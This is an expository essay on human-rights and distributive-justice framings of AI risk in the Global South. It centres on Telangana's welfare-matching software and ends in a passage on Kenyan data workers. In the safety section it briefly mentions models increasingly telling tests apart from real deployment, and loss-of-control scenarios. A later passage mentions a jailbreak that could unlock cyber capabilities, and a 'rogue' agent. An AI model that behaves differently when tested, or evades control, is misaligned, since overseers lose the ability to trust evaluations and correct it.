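# Human Rights and Distributive Justice as a Way of Framing AI Risk in the Global South

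## Two ways to describe what can go wrong with AI

People who study and govern artificial intelligence describe its dangers in at least two ways. In the technical safety framing, AI risk is a property of models that engineers measure by testing and reduce through better design and safeguards. In the rights framing, AI harm is a violation of somebody's human rights, or an unfair distribution of burdens and benefits, and a government or company has to answer for it. Many advocates of the rights framing work in the Global South, the mostly formerly colonised, lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The Global South is a political grouping, and its countries differ widely in wealth, law and administrative capacity.

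### A refused ration card

Bismillah Bee, a widow in the Indian city of Hyderabad, peels garlic for a living. Her household had a card for subsidised rice, at one rupee a kilogram against a market price of about 40. Officials of the state of Telangana cancelled the card in 2016, left her renewal application undecided for four years, and rejected it in 2021 on the ground that the family owned a car, which it did not. Telangana checks welfare claims with Samagra Vedika, software that draws on as many as 30 government databases and estimates which records belong to the same person. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) traced the mistake to this software, which had matched Bee's husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. When Bee produced the real owner's details, officials agreed that the match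 was wrong but then refused her on the ground that her family's income was too high, although it was under the limit.

One way to describe this is as an error rate. The state government has said that its system links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in under five percent of cases. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official at its IT department, told reporters for South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) that the system's efficiency in filtering out spurious applications had risen from 84 to 95 percent. On this description, Bee is a false positive, a legitimate claimant whom the system flagged as ineligible, and the remedy is cleaner records, better matching or a stricter threshold for declaring a match. These improvements are worth making because each percentage point of error means 10,000 wrong tags across a million households, and better matching also helps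 families who would never have complained.

The other description is that a state took food from a poor family without giving them a fair chance to object. Amnesty International (2024) described the Telangana reports this way, citing the rights to social security and redress. This description makes it useful to ask who made the decision, on what evidence, and who can reverse it. The answers include facts that an error rate leaves out. The rules still required officials to verify claims in person and let them overrule the software if they gave reasons, but nobody visited Bee. The burden of proof fell on the people the state had struck off.

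Litigation took this second approach. In *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court of India took up a petition about 1.9 million ration cards that the state had cancelled without a hearing. The judges ordered field checks of the cancelled cards and told the state to consider cardholders' complaints without undue delay. The order does not mention an algorithm. The Pulitzer Center reporters found that by July 2022 officials had processed 205,734 recheck requests and approved 15,471 of them, or 7.5 percent. That figure covers only people who had applied and received a decision, so it is not an error rate for all the cancellations, let alone for the software.

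Better matching would not have helped Bee once officials had admitted the mistake and still turned her away. A right to a hearing also does little for a family that never learns why its card stopped working.

### Thresholds, tests and the worries behind them

Most AI safety researchers study systems very different from Telangana's record-matching. They focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and have two main worries about them.

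The first is misuse, in which someone uses a model to run a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. For that to happen, a system would need the relevant capabilities, a tendency to use them against its developers' or users' intentions, and a setting that gave it room to act. In the worst case, both worries concern catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a global scale, up to human extinction.

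In the usual method, a developer first names a dangerous capability and sets a threshold for it. Evaluators then test the model with standard question sets, simulated tasks, or "red teams" of specialists who try to make it misbehave. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer applies measures it promised in advance, such as tighter security, restricted access or a halt to development. These promises are called if-then commitments. OpenAI's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, has two levels. If a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, it is rated "High" and the company must put safeguards in place. If it could open unprecedented routes, it is rated "Critical" and development stops until safeguards reach a specified standard. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

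Governments take part through AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. Liz Orembo of the policy institute Research ICT Africa points out in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) that the institutes' access to these models generally depends on voluntary arrangements with the companies.

Testing before release can catch a danger before anyone gets hurt, but safety researchers openly acknowledge its weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that test results do not reliably predict what happens in use, and that models increasingly distinguish a test from real deployment. Company frameworks rarely state risk limits in numbers, although aviation and nuclear power do. Most of these frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber capabilities, and autonomous behaviour. Only a minority add anything like unlawful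 discrimination at scale, so a case like Bee's would fall outside nearly all of them.

The research agenda is broader than the company frameworks, though. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on assessing downstream impacts as well as one on loss of control. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes incident records up to August 2026 that cover harms to rights as well as to physical safety and economic assets.

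### Human rights, and who owes what to whom

Human rights are rights that people have because they are human, whatever their nationality, sex, religion or other status. The United Nations, in *What Are Human Rights?*, gives life, liberty, free expression, work and education as examples. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three senses of the term: a set of moral claims, a body of law, and a social movement that uses both to criticise institutions. Someone who says that an algorithm violated a right may mean that it was morally wrong, that it was illegal, or that people should organise against it, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

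The legal part starts with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948, after the Second World War and the Holocaust. Its 30 articles cover both civil and political rights, such as privacy and free expression, and economic and social rights, such as social security. The drafting committee included members from China, Chile, India, Lebanon and the Soviet Union as well as the Western powers. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite this membership against the charge that human rights are a Western export, though they concede that Western states have sometimes used rights claims strategically.

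The Declaration is not a treaty, but in 1966 governments agreed on two that make its contents binding on the states that join them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy and free expression, among other things, while social security comes under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. *International Human Rights Law*, by Kenya's national human rights commission (KNCHR), calls the Declaration and the two covenants the International Bill of Human Rights. According to the United Nations, every UN member state has ratified at least one of the nine core human rights treaties, and 80 percent have ratified four or more.

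In international human rights law, every right connects a rights-holder, who has the claim, with a duty-bearer, primarily the state. The state must respect the right, which Diakonia's *International human rights law* describes as refraining from interfering with it or curtailing it. The state must also protect the right by stopping others, including companies, from violating it, and fulfil it by taking active steps so that people can enjoy it. In a food scheme, for example, the state respects the right by not arbitrarily cancelling a family's card, protects it by supervising the contractors, and fulfils it by funding and running the scheme. It is harder to say how far the duty to protect life extends to dangers that have not yet materialised.

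The covenant lets states realise economic and social rights progressively, within the resources they have, so a poor country does not break the law merely by having a limited welfare system. Amnesty International, citing the UN committee that oversees the covenant, says states must still secure minimum essential levels of benefits for everybody.

A duty-bearer that violates a right owes the person a remedy, which can be a hearing, restoration of what the person lost, compensation, or a guarantee that the violation will not happen again. For Bee, that might mean a working ration card, payment for the years without one, and a change in how officials treat a disputed match. Halving the false positive rate would not by itself provide any of these.

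### What companies owe: the UN Guiding Principles

Treaties bind states, but private companies build most AI systems. For example, Posidex, a private firm, supplied the matching technology in Telangana. The standard text on companies' human rights responsibilities is the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Its 31 principles cover the state's duty to protect people against abuse by businesses, the responsibility of businesses to respect human rights, and access to remedy. The *Guiding Principles* state that they create no new obligations in international law. They set a standard of conduct for every company, whatever its size or sector, and leave legal liability mostly to national law.

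A company meets the standard largely through human rights due diligence, a process with four steps. It assesses the actual and potential effects of its business on people's rights, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked, and reports on it publicly. Unlike in ordinary corporate risk management, the company has to look for risks to rights-holders as well as to itself, and it should consult the people it might affect, in a language they can use. It must repeat the process as its products and markets change.

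How much a company has to do depends on its connection to the harm. A company that causes a harm should stop and help to put it right. One that contributes should end its own contribution and use whatever leverage it has over the others involved. A company linked to the harm only through a business relationship, such as with a customer who misuses its product, should also use its leverage and consider ending the relationship if that fails. The Guiding Principles do not require it to provide the remedy itself. This last category could matter a great deal for AI, because the maker of a model may be several contracts away from the clerk who refuses a claim.

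Companies cannot deal with everything at once, so the text includes a test of severity. It has three parts:

- scale, or how grave the harm is
- scope, or how many people it reaches
- irremediable character, or whether anyone can still put it right.

A company that has to choose should start with the most severe impacts, or with those that would become impossible to repair if it delayed. Wrongful loss of food rations would rank high. Hunger is grave, and the Telangana reporters concluded that thousands of families had wrongly lost food support. Although the state can pay back the price of the rice, it cannot give Bee back the months she spent going from office to office while her husband was dying of cancer. Severity is relative under the test, since the company compares its impacts with one another. Probability is not one of the test's three parts, so it is somewhat unclear how to rank an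 enormous harm that may never happen.

### Fair shares

Distributive justice is the part of ethics concerned with how people ought to share benefits, burdens and risks. It overlaps with human rights, but a government could guarantee everyone the legal minimum and still allow everything above that minimum to be divided very unequally. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept this criticism of human rights, which they associate with Marxist scholars and the historian Samuel Moyn. They claim only that rights cover an especially important set of demands, so respecting rights is necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI.

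Unequal use of AI shows how the two descriptions differ. Bengio and colleagues reproduce estimates, largely from Microsoft, that more than half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI tools, compared with less than a tenth in many lower-income economies. It would be hard to name a duty-bearer who violated a right in this case, but one can reasonably ask whether the gap is fair.

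The harm from errors is also distributed, and the technical choice of a threshold for flagging fraud helps decide who bears it. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty, told the Pulitzer Center reporters that engineers have to balance wrongly flagged claims against missed fraud, because reducing one risks raising the other. Nolan argued that a state that paid for an anti-fraud system needs to show savings, and so has a reason to accept more false matches. The state keeps the savings while eligible families go without food.

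### A contested word

Orembo offers the most useful vocabulary for the dispute by distinguishing model risk from deployment risk. Model risk comes from what an AI system is capable of, such as deception or help with weapons. Deployment risk comes from how particular institutions use a system on particular people, such as a credit score that shuts out informal workers or a medical translator used in a language that nobody tested. Orembo argues that a model can pass every frontier evaluation and still do harm elsewhere, because the institutions around it are different.

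The distinction between the two is not sharp. Bengio and colleagues themselves say the danger of losing control depends partly on deployment: how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what the system can reach, and what its operators permit it to do. And a welfare database with bad matching has a defect in its software as well as in the office that uses it. The distinction is best used as a guide to where to look first.

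Governments first examined frontier AI closely in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit hosted by the United Kingdom at Bletchley Park. In the Bletchley Declaration, they singled out misuse, control and cybersecurity as concerns about frontier AI, and also acknowledged effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Much of the work that followed addressed the first group of concerns, including the *International AI Safety Report* and the promise developers made at a second summit, in Seoul in 2024, to publish safety frameworks.

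Many rights advocates framed their case as an answer to this agenda, but they had older work to draw on. The Institute for Human Rights and Business complained in *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023), about three months before Bletchley, that human rights hardly featured in government and company plans for AI. It pointed to existing guidance, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendations and a 2021 report by an advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council.

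The scope of "safety" has continued to change since. The first *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Bengio and colleagues dropped these from the 2026 edition after consultation, reasoning that a scientific review is most useful where uncertainty is greatest and that a new UN scientific panel would consider the broader concerns. This is a sensible division of work, but it means that a report on "AI safety" no longer covers much of what the rights framing is about. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's electronics and IT minister, wrote that for India and the Global South AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and called for fair access to computing power and data.

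Orembo would keep the safety vocabulary, which some critics want to drop altogether, and broaden what it covers. On this view, worries about frontier models deserve serious attention, and an automated welfare system whose decisions people cannot appeal is also a safety problem.

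## The argument for putting rights and fair distribution first

On Orembo's broader meaning of safety, Bismillah Bee's ration card and a model that helps novices build weapons belong on the same list of dangers. Many advocates of the rights framing want more than a longer list. They argue that governments should begin with people's rights and with fair shares, and treat the testing of models as one tool among several. The argument has four premises:

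1. What counts as an AI risk is a choice, and nobody can simply read it off the model.
2. The people who make that choice are mostly not the people with the most to lose from it.
3. A violation of a right has a victim, a responsible party and a remedy, and a risk score has none of these.
4. The burdens and benefits of AI fall on different people, and the division is unfair.

Different authors base the argument on different premises. In *AI and the Global South*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun (2019) is mainly concerned with people who have no access to human rights law or to institutions that could give them a remedy. Prabhakaran and colleagues focus mainly on what rights add to a technical description of harm. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) concentrate on the choices behind the word "risk".

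Putting rights first can mean two things. A government might spend its money and attention on documented violations before it turns to dangers that have not happened yet. Or it might base its rules for every danger, including catastrophic ones, on human rights law. The second approach is easier to defend, and 80 organisations and experts endorsed it in October 2026 in *Centering human rights in AI governance*, an open letter from MAP-AI, a project that a law university in Delhi runs with the Global Network Initiative. The signatories welcomed the new attention to AI risk and asked that it "reinforce, rather than displace" concern for harms already documented.

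### Choosing what to call a risk

Domino and Weedon argue that a risk that looks like an objective property of a model results from human decisions about what to name, measure and address. One of their examples began in June 2026, when Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government soon issued an export control directive, and Anthropic suspended access. Officials pointed to a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that could unlock offensive cyber capabilities. Anthropic disputed this, and the government eventually lifted the restrictions. Most of the discussion was about capabilities and thresholds, and Anthropic later published a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Domino and Weedon point out that the government had set out no clear process or standard of evidence for its order. No test of the model could have settled whether that was acceptable.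 They similarly complain that early coverage of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face focused more on a "rogue" agent than on how people had designed the exercise.

They also look at the many existing lists of AI risks. Companies write these lists partly for operational reasons, such as setting priorities and complying with regulation, but a published list can also influence which dangers everyone else takes seriously. A list organised by system tends to direct readers to technical safeguards, while one organised by cause may show them where in the supply chain to intervene.

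In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the law professor Margot Kaminski (2023) explains the legal consequences when officials call a harm a risk. The mathematical definition of risk multiplies the probability of an event by the size of the loss, so harms that are easy to count tend to crowd out harms that are not. Analysts then add up the results across a population, so a large enough gain to the public can obscure an enormous loss to one person. They have also tended to set acceptable levels of risk based on an average person, typically an adult white man, which can leave out anyone who differs from him.

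Kaminski's other main complaint is that risk regulation tends to assume a technology will go ahead and needs fixing. She calls this "techno-correctionist", a term she borrows from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. Rights law more readily provides a reason to stop a technology. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* quotes a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution from March 2024 that calls on states to give up AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law.

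People choose which dangers to test for, but that choice doesn't determine the results. Whether a model gives a novice real help with a pathogen doesn't depend on how anyone frames the risk. The vocabulary of risk can also include inequality. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had experts judge 24 AI risks. Even in a scenario where society takes pragmatic precautions, the experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 10 percent for inequality and unemployment and for the centralisation of power, as they did for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. Nobody can check these judgements yet, but they show that risk specialists do rank distributive harms among the worst. Company frameworks mostly leave such harms out, and that looks like a choice.

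Kaminski's criticism also applies only to the lighter form of risk regulation that lawmakers have mostly used for AI. She notes that American regulators of medicines and nuclear reactors are stricter, starting with a ban and lifting it only when a product is shown to be safe enough. Calling something a rights violation is itself a choice with drawbacks. So the premise gives a reason to ask who chose the list of dangers and why, but it does not show that a list based on rights would be better.

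### Who gets to choose

Arun has a more complicated picture of the people left out than the phrase "Global South" suggests. Heath (2020), in *AI and the Global South*, a summary of Arun's chapter, describes four patterns of exploitation:

- A company in the North exports a product that proves harmful elsewhere, as Facebook did in Myanmar.
- A local elite builds the system. The software billionaire Nandan Nilekani helped to create Aadhaar, India's biometric identity database, which has shut some people out of welfare.
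- European governments and humanitarian agencies collect biometric data from refugees, who are in a poor position to refuse.
- China sells surveillance technology to authoritarian governments in other Southern countries, such as Ethiopia and Zimbabwe.

Only the Myanmar case fits the simple pattern of Northern companies harming people in the South. Arun therefore writes of many "Souths", which include refugees in Europe and exclude the political and business elites of India, Mexico and China. Who makes the decisions and who suffers the consequences depends more on power than on geography. Arun adds that harm is likely to be worse in Southern countries because fewer institutions there can protect marginalised people.

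This makes the premise more accurate but harder to use as a slogan, because a government that speaks for the Global South at a summit may be running the system that hurts its own citizens. The meaning of "Global South" is also unsettled. In *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners of AI ethics, whose definitions ranged from geographic regions to places with a colonial past.

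*The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (2022), by the legal scholar Anna Su, cites a survey of AI ethics guidelines that found none from African or Latin American countries. Prabhakaran and colleagues reviewed 138 papers and abstracts from the 2019 and 2020 meetings of FAT*, a leading academic conference on fairness in algorithms. One research paper and two tutorials engaged with human rights scholarship, and another twelve papers used the phrase "human rights" without developing it. They also found that fairness researchers rely heavily on American civil rights law, and so write often about race and gender but rarely about religion or language. The Universal Declaration gives all four equal standing. These counts are several years old and describe research on fairness, so they are weak evidence of who sets the agenda for frontier models today. The Knight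 First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that current risk management practice suits the workflows of large technology companies and the mostly technical experts they employ.

Leaving the people affected out of a decision does not prove that the decision was bad. An engineer in California might choose to work on the same dangers as a garlic peeler in Hyderabad would. The exclusion matters more when the people affected would disagree with the designers or know something the designers do not. Bee's family, for example, could have told any visitor that her husband pulled a rickshaw and owned no car.

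The advocates are open to the same complaint. Arun wrote from Yale and Harvard, Prabhakaran and colleagues from two technology companies, a research institute and an AI laboratory in the United States and Britain, and Domino and Weedon from Harvard and Columbia. Their arguments can still be right, but if exclusion is the problem, changing the vocabulary will not fix it by itself, and changing who takes part might help under either vocabulary. Kaminski describes one established form of risk regulation, from American environmental law, that works as democratic oversight.

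### A victim, a responsible party and a remedy

Prabhakaran and colleagues want researchers to shift their focus from machines and their biases to people and the risks to their rights. A research team would identify the rights-holders, work out which of their rights are at stake, and then look for conflicts with the claims of others. Suppose a platform's moderation software removes posts in one dialect more often than posts in another. A technical report would give the error rate for each dialect. A rights analysis would start with the people who write in the dialect that is removed more often, who lose some of their freedom of expression and face discrimination in exercising it. It would then consider the audience, because a looser filter might expose other people to more abuse. The gap in error rates is still useful evidence, but the rights analysis also identifies whose claims the platform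 has to weigh.

Courts and human rights bodies have also spent decades debating what terms such as equality and discrimination mean in real disputes, which narrows the range of possible meanings. By contrast, Su notes that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has counted at least 21 definitions of fairness, each with its own political assumptions. Researchers at Chatham House argue that AI governance has wrongly overlooked the clarity of human rights, along with their international acceptance and working mechanisms for accountability.

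That history produced a test that a government must pass when it restricts a right. As summarised in Just Security, the restriction must have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and it must be necessary and proportionate. Telangana's aim of stopping fraud was legitimate, but cancelling cards without a hearing is much harder to call necessary, because officials could have held hearings and still caught the fraud. One can make this argument without knowing how accurate the software was.

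People whose rights are violated can also seek a remedy. *Toward Empowering AI Governance with Redress Mechanisms* notes that the channels for doing so include national courts and international human rights bodies. Kaminski observes that risk regulation typically offers no such route. Without one, a person harmed when a safeguard fails may get nothing, and regulators lose a source of information, since lawsuits are one way they learn that a rule is not working.

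Courts have sometimes protected people from harmful government uses of automated systems. Su describes a case in Arkansas, where the state introduced an algorithm to save money and it sharply cut the care hours of severely disabled people. Some were left for hours without food, medicine or access to a toilet. A court barred the state from using the algorithm. In Britain, a court ruled that police use of facial recognition had breached human rights and data protection law, although it did not halt all use of the technology.

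Still, the contrast between rights claims and risk scores is less sharp than the premise suggests. A rights claim usually begins with somebody who knows that something went wrong, but the person harmed may not know. *Reframing AI governance through a political economy lens* (2023), a submission to the UN by the Indian research and advocacy group IT for Change, cites a 2014 experiment in which users whose gender was set to female saw fewer online advertisements for high-paying jobs. No woman could have noticed this by looking at her own screen. The researchers could not tell what had caused it, because they could see too little of the advertising system. The experiment established a pattern but did not identify a particular victim or a responsible party.

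Kaminski notes that lawmakers often use the word "risk" in these situations, when a long or unclear chain of causes separates the harm from anyone who could answer for it. AI produces many such situations. Risk methods also work in advance, while a remedy mostly comes after the family has already gone hungry. A sensible rights-based regulator would need statistical audits to find violations. The premise does establish that the regulator's job continues after the audit.

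### What would make a division unfair

The argument about distribution is separate from the argument about rights and needs its own support. Advocates cite many examples of burdens. The MAP-AI letter lists the exploitation of data workers, the environmental costs of new infrastructure and more intensive surveillance. In *"Sacrifice subjects" and a proposal for people-first technology regulation*, the policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy calls communities that bear such compounding risks "sacrifice subjects", after the "sacrifice zones" of the environmental justice movement. As for the benefits, IT for Change points out that the dominant companies and infrastructure are American or Chinese.

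All this shows that the division is unequal, but calling it unfair requires a standard, and philosophers have proposed several. The simplest is to add up everyone's gains and losses and choose whatever gives the largest total. If gains and losses are measured in money, a loss of 100 counts the same whoever bears it.

Very few people believe that losing a given sum is equally bad for everyone, because the same sum matters more to someone who has little. One way to express this is to set the value of an income equal to its square root. If a household with an income of 400 loses 100, the value of its income falls from 20 to about 17.32, a loss of about 2.68. If a household with an income of 40,000 loses 100, the value falls from 200 to about 199.75, a loss of about 0.25. The poorer household's loss of value is nearly eleven times as large.

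The square root can represent either welfare or a moral judgement. If it represents welfare, it means only that an extra 100 does less good for a rich family than for a poor one. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, can accept this and still add up everyone's welfare equally. The moral judgement is that a gain in welfare is itself worth more when it goes to somebody badly off, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the priority view. Someone who holds this view would apply a second weighting on top of the first, for example by taking the square root again.

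The choice of formula makes a large difference. The table also covers the logarithm, a common alternative in economics. The table's last column shows how many households on 40,000 would each have to gain 100 to outweigh the poor household's loss.

| How value depends on income | Loss of 100 at 400 | Loss of 100 at 40,000 | Ratio | Rich households needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to income | 100 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
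| Square root | 2.68 | 0.25 | 10.7 | 11 |
| Square root taken twice | 0.310 | 0.0088 | 35 | 36 |
| Logarithm | 0.288 | 0.0025 | 115 | 116 |

An anti-fraud system might wrongly take 100 from one poor family and save 100 each for some number of comfortable taxpayers. A ministry that adds up money will approve the system once two taxpayers benefit, while a ministry that uses the square root will approve it only once eleven do. No formula is the correct one, and a real ministry would have to defend its choice in public. But the example shows that a cost-benefit calculation in plain money already contains an answer to a question of justice, one that disadvantages the poor.

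### Where rights and justice part

However steep the weighting, enough small gains to the rich will outweigh the poor family's loss, as the last column of the table shows. A right is supposed to prevent that, which is one difference between the two halves of the argument. The state may not cancel a family's food without a hearing, whether this would save money for eleven taxpayers or eleven million. Most rights have limits, but a government has to justify each limit under the test of necessity and proportion, and savings to many taxpayers are not automatically enough.

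The other difference, that a society can respect every minimum and still grow more unequal, favours justice. The historian Samuel Moyn's main argument in *Not Enough* (2018) is that the human rights movement concerned itself with sufficiency and had little to say about equality. Moyn imagines a rich man who owns everything but keeps everybody else above the minimum. Nobody's basic rights are violated in that world, but most people would still think something was wrong with it. Su also quotes Moyn's description of human rights as a "powerless companion" to the widening gap between rich and poor.

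Even if every welfare office gave people a fair hearing and every data worker earned a decent wage, nearly all the profit from AI could still go to the owners of a few companies, and lawyers would struggle to find a human rights violation.

Prabhakaran and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that some minimums rise. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gives everyone a right to the "highest attainable" standard of health. If cheap AI tools let a poor country detect diseases it previously could not, as software for diabetic eye disease already does in India, a higher standard of health becomes attainable and the state owes its citizens more. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that the right to health may in time become a right to benefit from AI services. The Universal Declaration also contains a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits,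 although the same article protects inventors' interests.

This extends the framing, because it lets a person complain about being left out of AI as well as about being harmed by it. But it still sets only a minimum, even if that minimum rises. IT for Change proposes measures that go well beyond a minimum: an international AI research centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, public money for AI research in developing countries, and a duty on companies that train models on public data to give something back. Any of these would be hard to derive from an individual right. They depend on a view about fair shares, and people who care only about rights could reasonably reject them.

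### Whose language is it?

A common objection holds that the language of human rights is Western, and that using it to govern AI repeats an old imperial habit. In *Savages, Victims, and Saviors* (2001), the Kenyan-born legal scholar Makau Mutua argued that much human rights writing tells the same story, in which a savage state, usually outside the West, brutalises a helpless victim until a saviour arrives, usually from the West or in the name of its values. The same story could be told about AI, with researchers in London or New York rescuing people in Hyderabad from their own government's software.

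Prabhakaran and colleagues reply by citing the political scientist Kathryn Sikkink, who found that people in Southern countries played a large part in the campaign for international protection of rights and helped create the bodies that began to enforce it. Anti-colonial movements also used the language of rights to resist outside control. Prabhakaran and colleagues add that belief in such rights finds some support in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western traditions. Philosophers call it an overlapping consensus when people with very different convictions agree on a rule, each for their own reasons. The paper also cites the political scientist Jack Donnelly, who credits the Universal Declaration with "relative universality", meaning that it is a minimal response to widely shared values and to the threats that modern institutions pose to human dignity.

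The reply is a good answer to the claim that rights belong to the West, but a weaker one to Mutua, whose complaint is mainly about who accuses, who suffers and who comes to help today. Rights language can express Northern judgements even if Southerners helped write it. The Telangana case fits Mutua's account badly, since an Indian petitioner brought it and India's Supreme Court heard it. The objection has more force when a foreign organisation brings the complaint and a foreign company decides how to respond.

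Culture also raises a more practical worry. *Cultural Differences as Excuses* (2020) argues that the human rights approach to AI has paid surprisingly little attention to cultural values, although human rights theorists have long discussed them, and that without them the approach may not transfer easily to non-Western settings. Prabhakaran and colleagues would treat rights as a baseline on which communities build their own rules. That is reasonable, but it postpones the difficult cases, in which a community's rule conflicts with the baseline.

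### Vague rules and weak enforcement

Critics also say that rights are too vague to guide engineers and too weak to restrain companies. The Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Beyond a Human Rights–Based Approach to AI Governance* summarises a paper in which the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha considers the charges that human rights are too Western, individualistic, narrow and abstract. Smuha rejects these as reasons to give up on rights, and sees an advantage in general wording because courts can apply it to technologies that no drafter foresaw. But Smuha also thinks that endorsing rights in principle is no longer enough, and calls for concrete rules and for institutions able to enforce them.

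Su is more doubtful about enforcement. Many companies have adopted the due diligence set out in the Guiding Principles, but mostly voluntarily, and Su expects companies to choose profit over rights fairly often when the two conflict. Regional systems such as the European one do somewhat better, but international bodies can do little to a company except shame it. Su cites SenseNets, a Chinese facial recognition company whose products became part of the mass surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and finds no clear legal remedy in that case, only the option of mobilising public opinion.

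This is the most damaging objection, because it undermines the premise about remedies in the places where advocates most want to use it. A court in Arkansas could stop an algorithm, but where courts are slow, expensive or obedient to the government, a person may have the same right and no way to use it. Arun recognises this problem, so he treats lack of access to remedies as part of what makes people vulnerable. Advocates can answer that company ethics codes are weaker still, and Su agrees that national law informed by human rights is better than self-regulation. That comparison is fair, but self-regulation is a low standard to measure against.

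Su also warns that rights work may come to resemble the risk management it was meant to correct. Monitoring bodies favor indicators, companies learn to fill them in, and people begin to mistake a good score for respect for rights. The rights that are easiest to measure then get most of the attention. Kaminski makes the same complaint about risk regulation, so switching from a risk framing to a rights framing may not avoid the problem.

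### Colonial structure and missing concepts

Some critics from the South and their allies think that the rights framing does not go deep enough. The best-known statement of this view is *Decolonial AI* (2020), in which Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac apply decolonial theory to AI. They start from the idea that patterns of power, which theorists call coloniality, outlasted formal colonial rule and persist in who does the work, who owns the results and whose knowledge counts. They look for these patterns in AI under the headings of oppression, exploitation and dispossession.

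The rights framing has difficulty with structural harm because a violation normally involves an identifiable party wronging an identifiable person. A structure can do harm through thousands of lawful contracts that nobody would think to challenge individually. *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) contrasts talk of "inclusive" AI governance led by Northern institutions with the concerns of critical and decolonial scholars, such as monopolies over infrastructure and regulation. Inclusion is worth less when someone else controls the infrastructure and the rules. IT for Change wants what it calls a "supra-liberal" framework, which would add collective rights and take account of historical injustice. It would also put preventing harm ahead of redress, the feature of rights that Prabhakaran and colleagues and the lawyers find most attractive.

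Decolonial critics diagnose the problem well but are less definite about how to fix it. A judge can order Telangana to recheck a card, but it is unclear what order would address coloniality, or who would issue it. IT for Change has gone further than most in proposing remedies, and many of them are familiar tools such as audits, public funding and impact assessments.

A related criticism draws on "epistemic injustice", the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers. It has two main forms. Testimonial injustice occurs when listeners give someone's word less credit because of prejudice. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot understand or explain their own experience because society has not developed the concepts. Fricker's standard example is sexual harassment before anyone had a name for it. A family whose ration card stops working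 is in a similar position if its members have never heard that software compares names across databases. They know they have done nothing wrong, but they cannot say what happened because they lack the idea of a false match.

Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, apply this to AI regulation. They argue that when powerful countries export both the systems and the rules, people elsewhere lose options in stages. Providers decide in advance how users can interact with a model. Local developers cannot afford to build alternatives, so the imported systems become hard to avoid in public life. Eventually people find it difficult to use their own concepts, and some of these may disappear. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it. They follow the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people can be dominated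 without knowing that someone has narrowed their options. They also quote African scholars who fear that chatbots with a built-in gender could bring foreign expectations of women into African communities, much as colonial rule did.

The account is plausible but almost entirely conceptual. Gwagwa and Mollema do not measure how far any community's concepts have changed, and people have often adapted foreign technology to their own purposes. The account also applies to the rights framing itself. A woman who has lost her rice must learn to describe this as a breach of the right to social security before institutions will consider her complaint.

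Yet Gwagwa and Mollema wanted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that UN members were due to settle in September 2024, to reinforce existing human rights norms. They proposed two principles for it: states should agree on the main benefits and harms of AI, with Southern experience included, and then coordinate their standards. Prabhakaran and colleagues give one reason critics may want to keep the language of human rights: a person who comes to a company or a ministry as a rights-holder has a kind of authority that a "consumer" or a "stakeholder" does not.

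## Kenyan workers who label data and moderate content

Since 2022, people who sorted violent and sexual material in Nairobi for foreign technology companies have brought rights claims in Kenya's courts. They say that the work made them ill and paid too little, and that the companies that gained most from it refuse to take responsibility for it. Much of this work exists to make social media and AI systems safer for other people, so the cases raise the question of whether a safety agenda should also count harm to these workers.

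### From contract to filter

Platforms and AI developers rarely employ these workers directly. They pay outsourcing companies to recruit and supervise them. In early 2019 Facebook, now part of Meta, hired Sama, a San Francisco company, to moderate content for sub-Saharan Africa. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang et al., 2026) describes how Sama recruited people across the region and moved them to a hub in Nairobi. Another contractor, Majorel, took over Facebook moderation from Sama in 2023, but Sama continued to label data for Meta until the spring of 2026.

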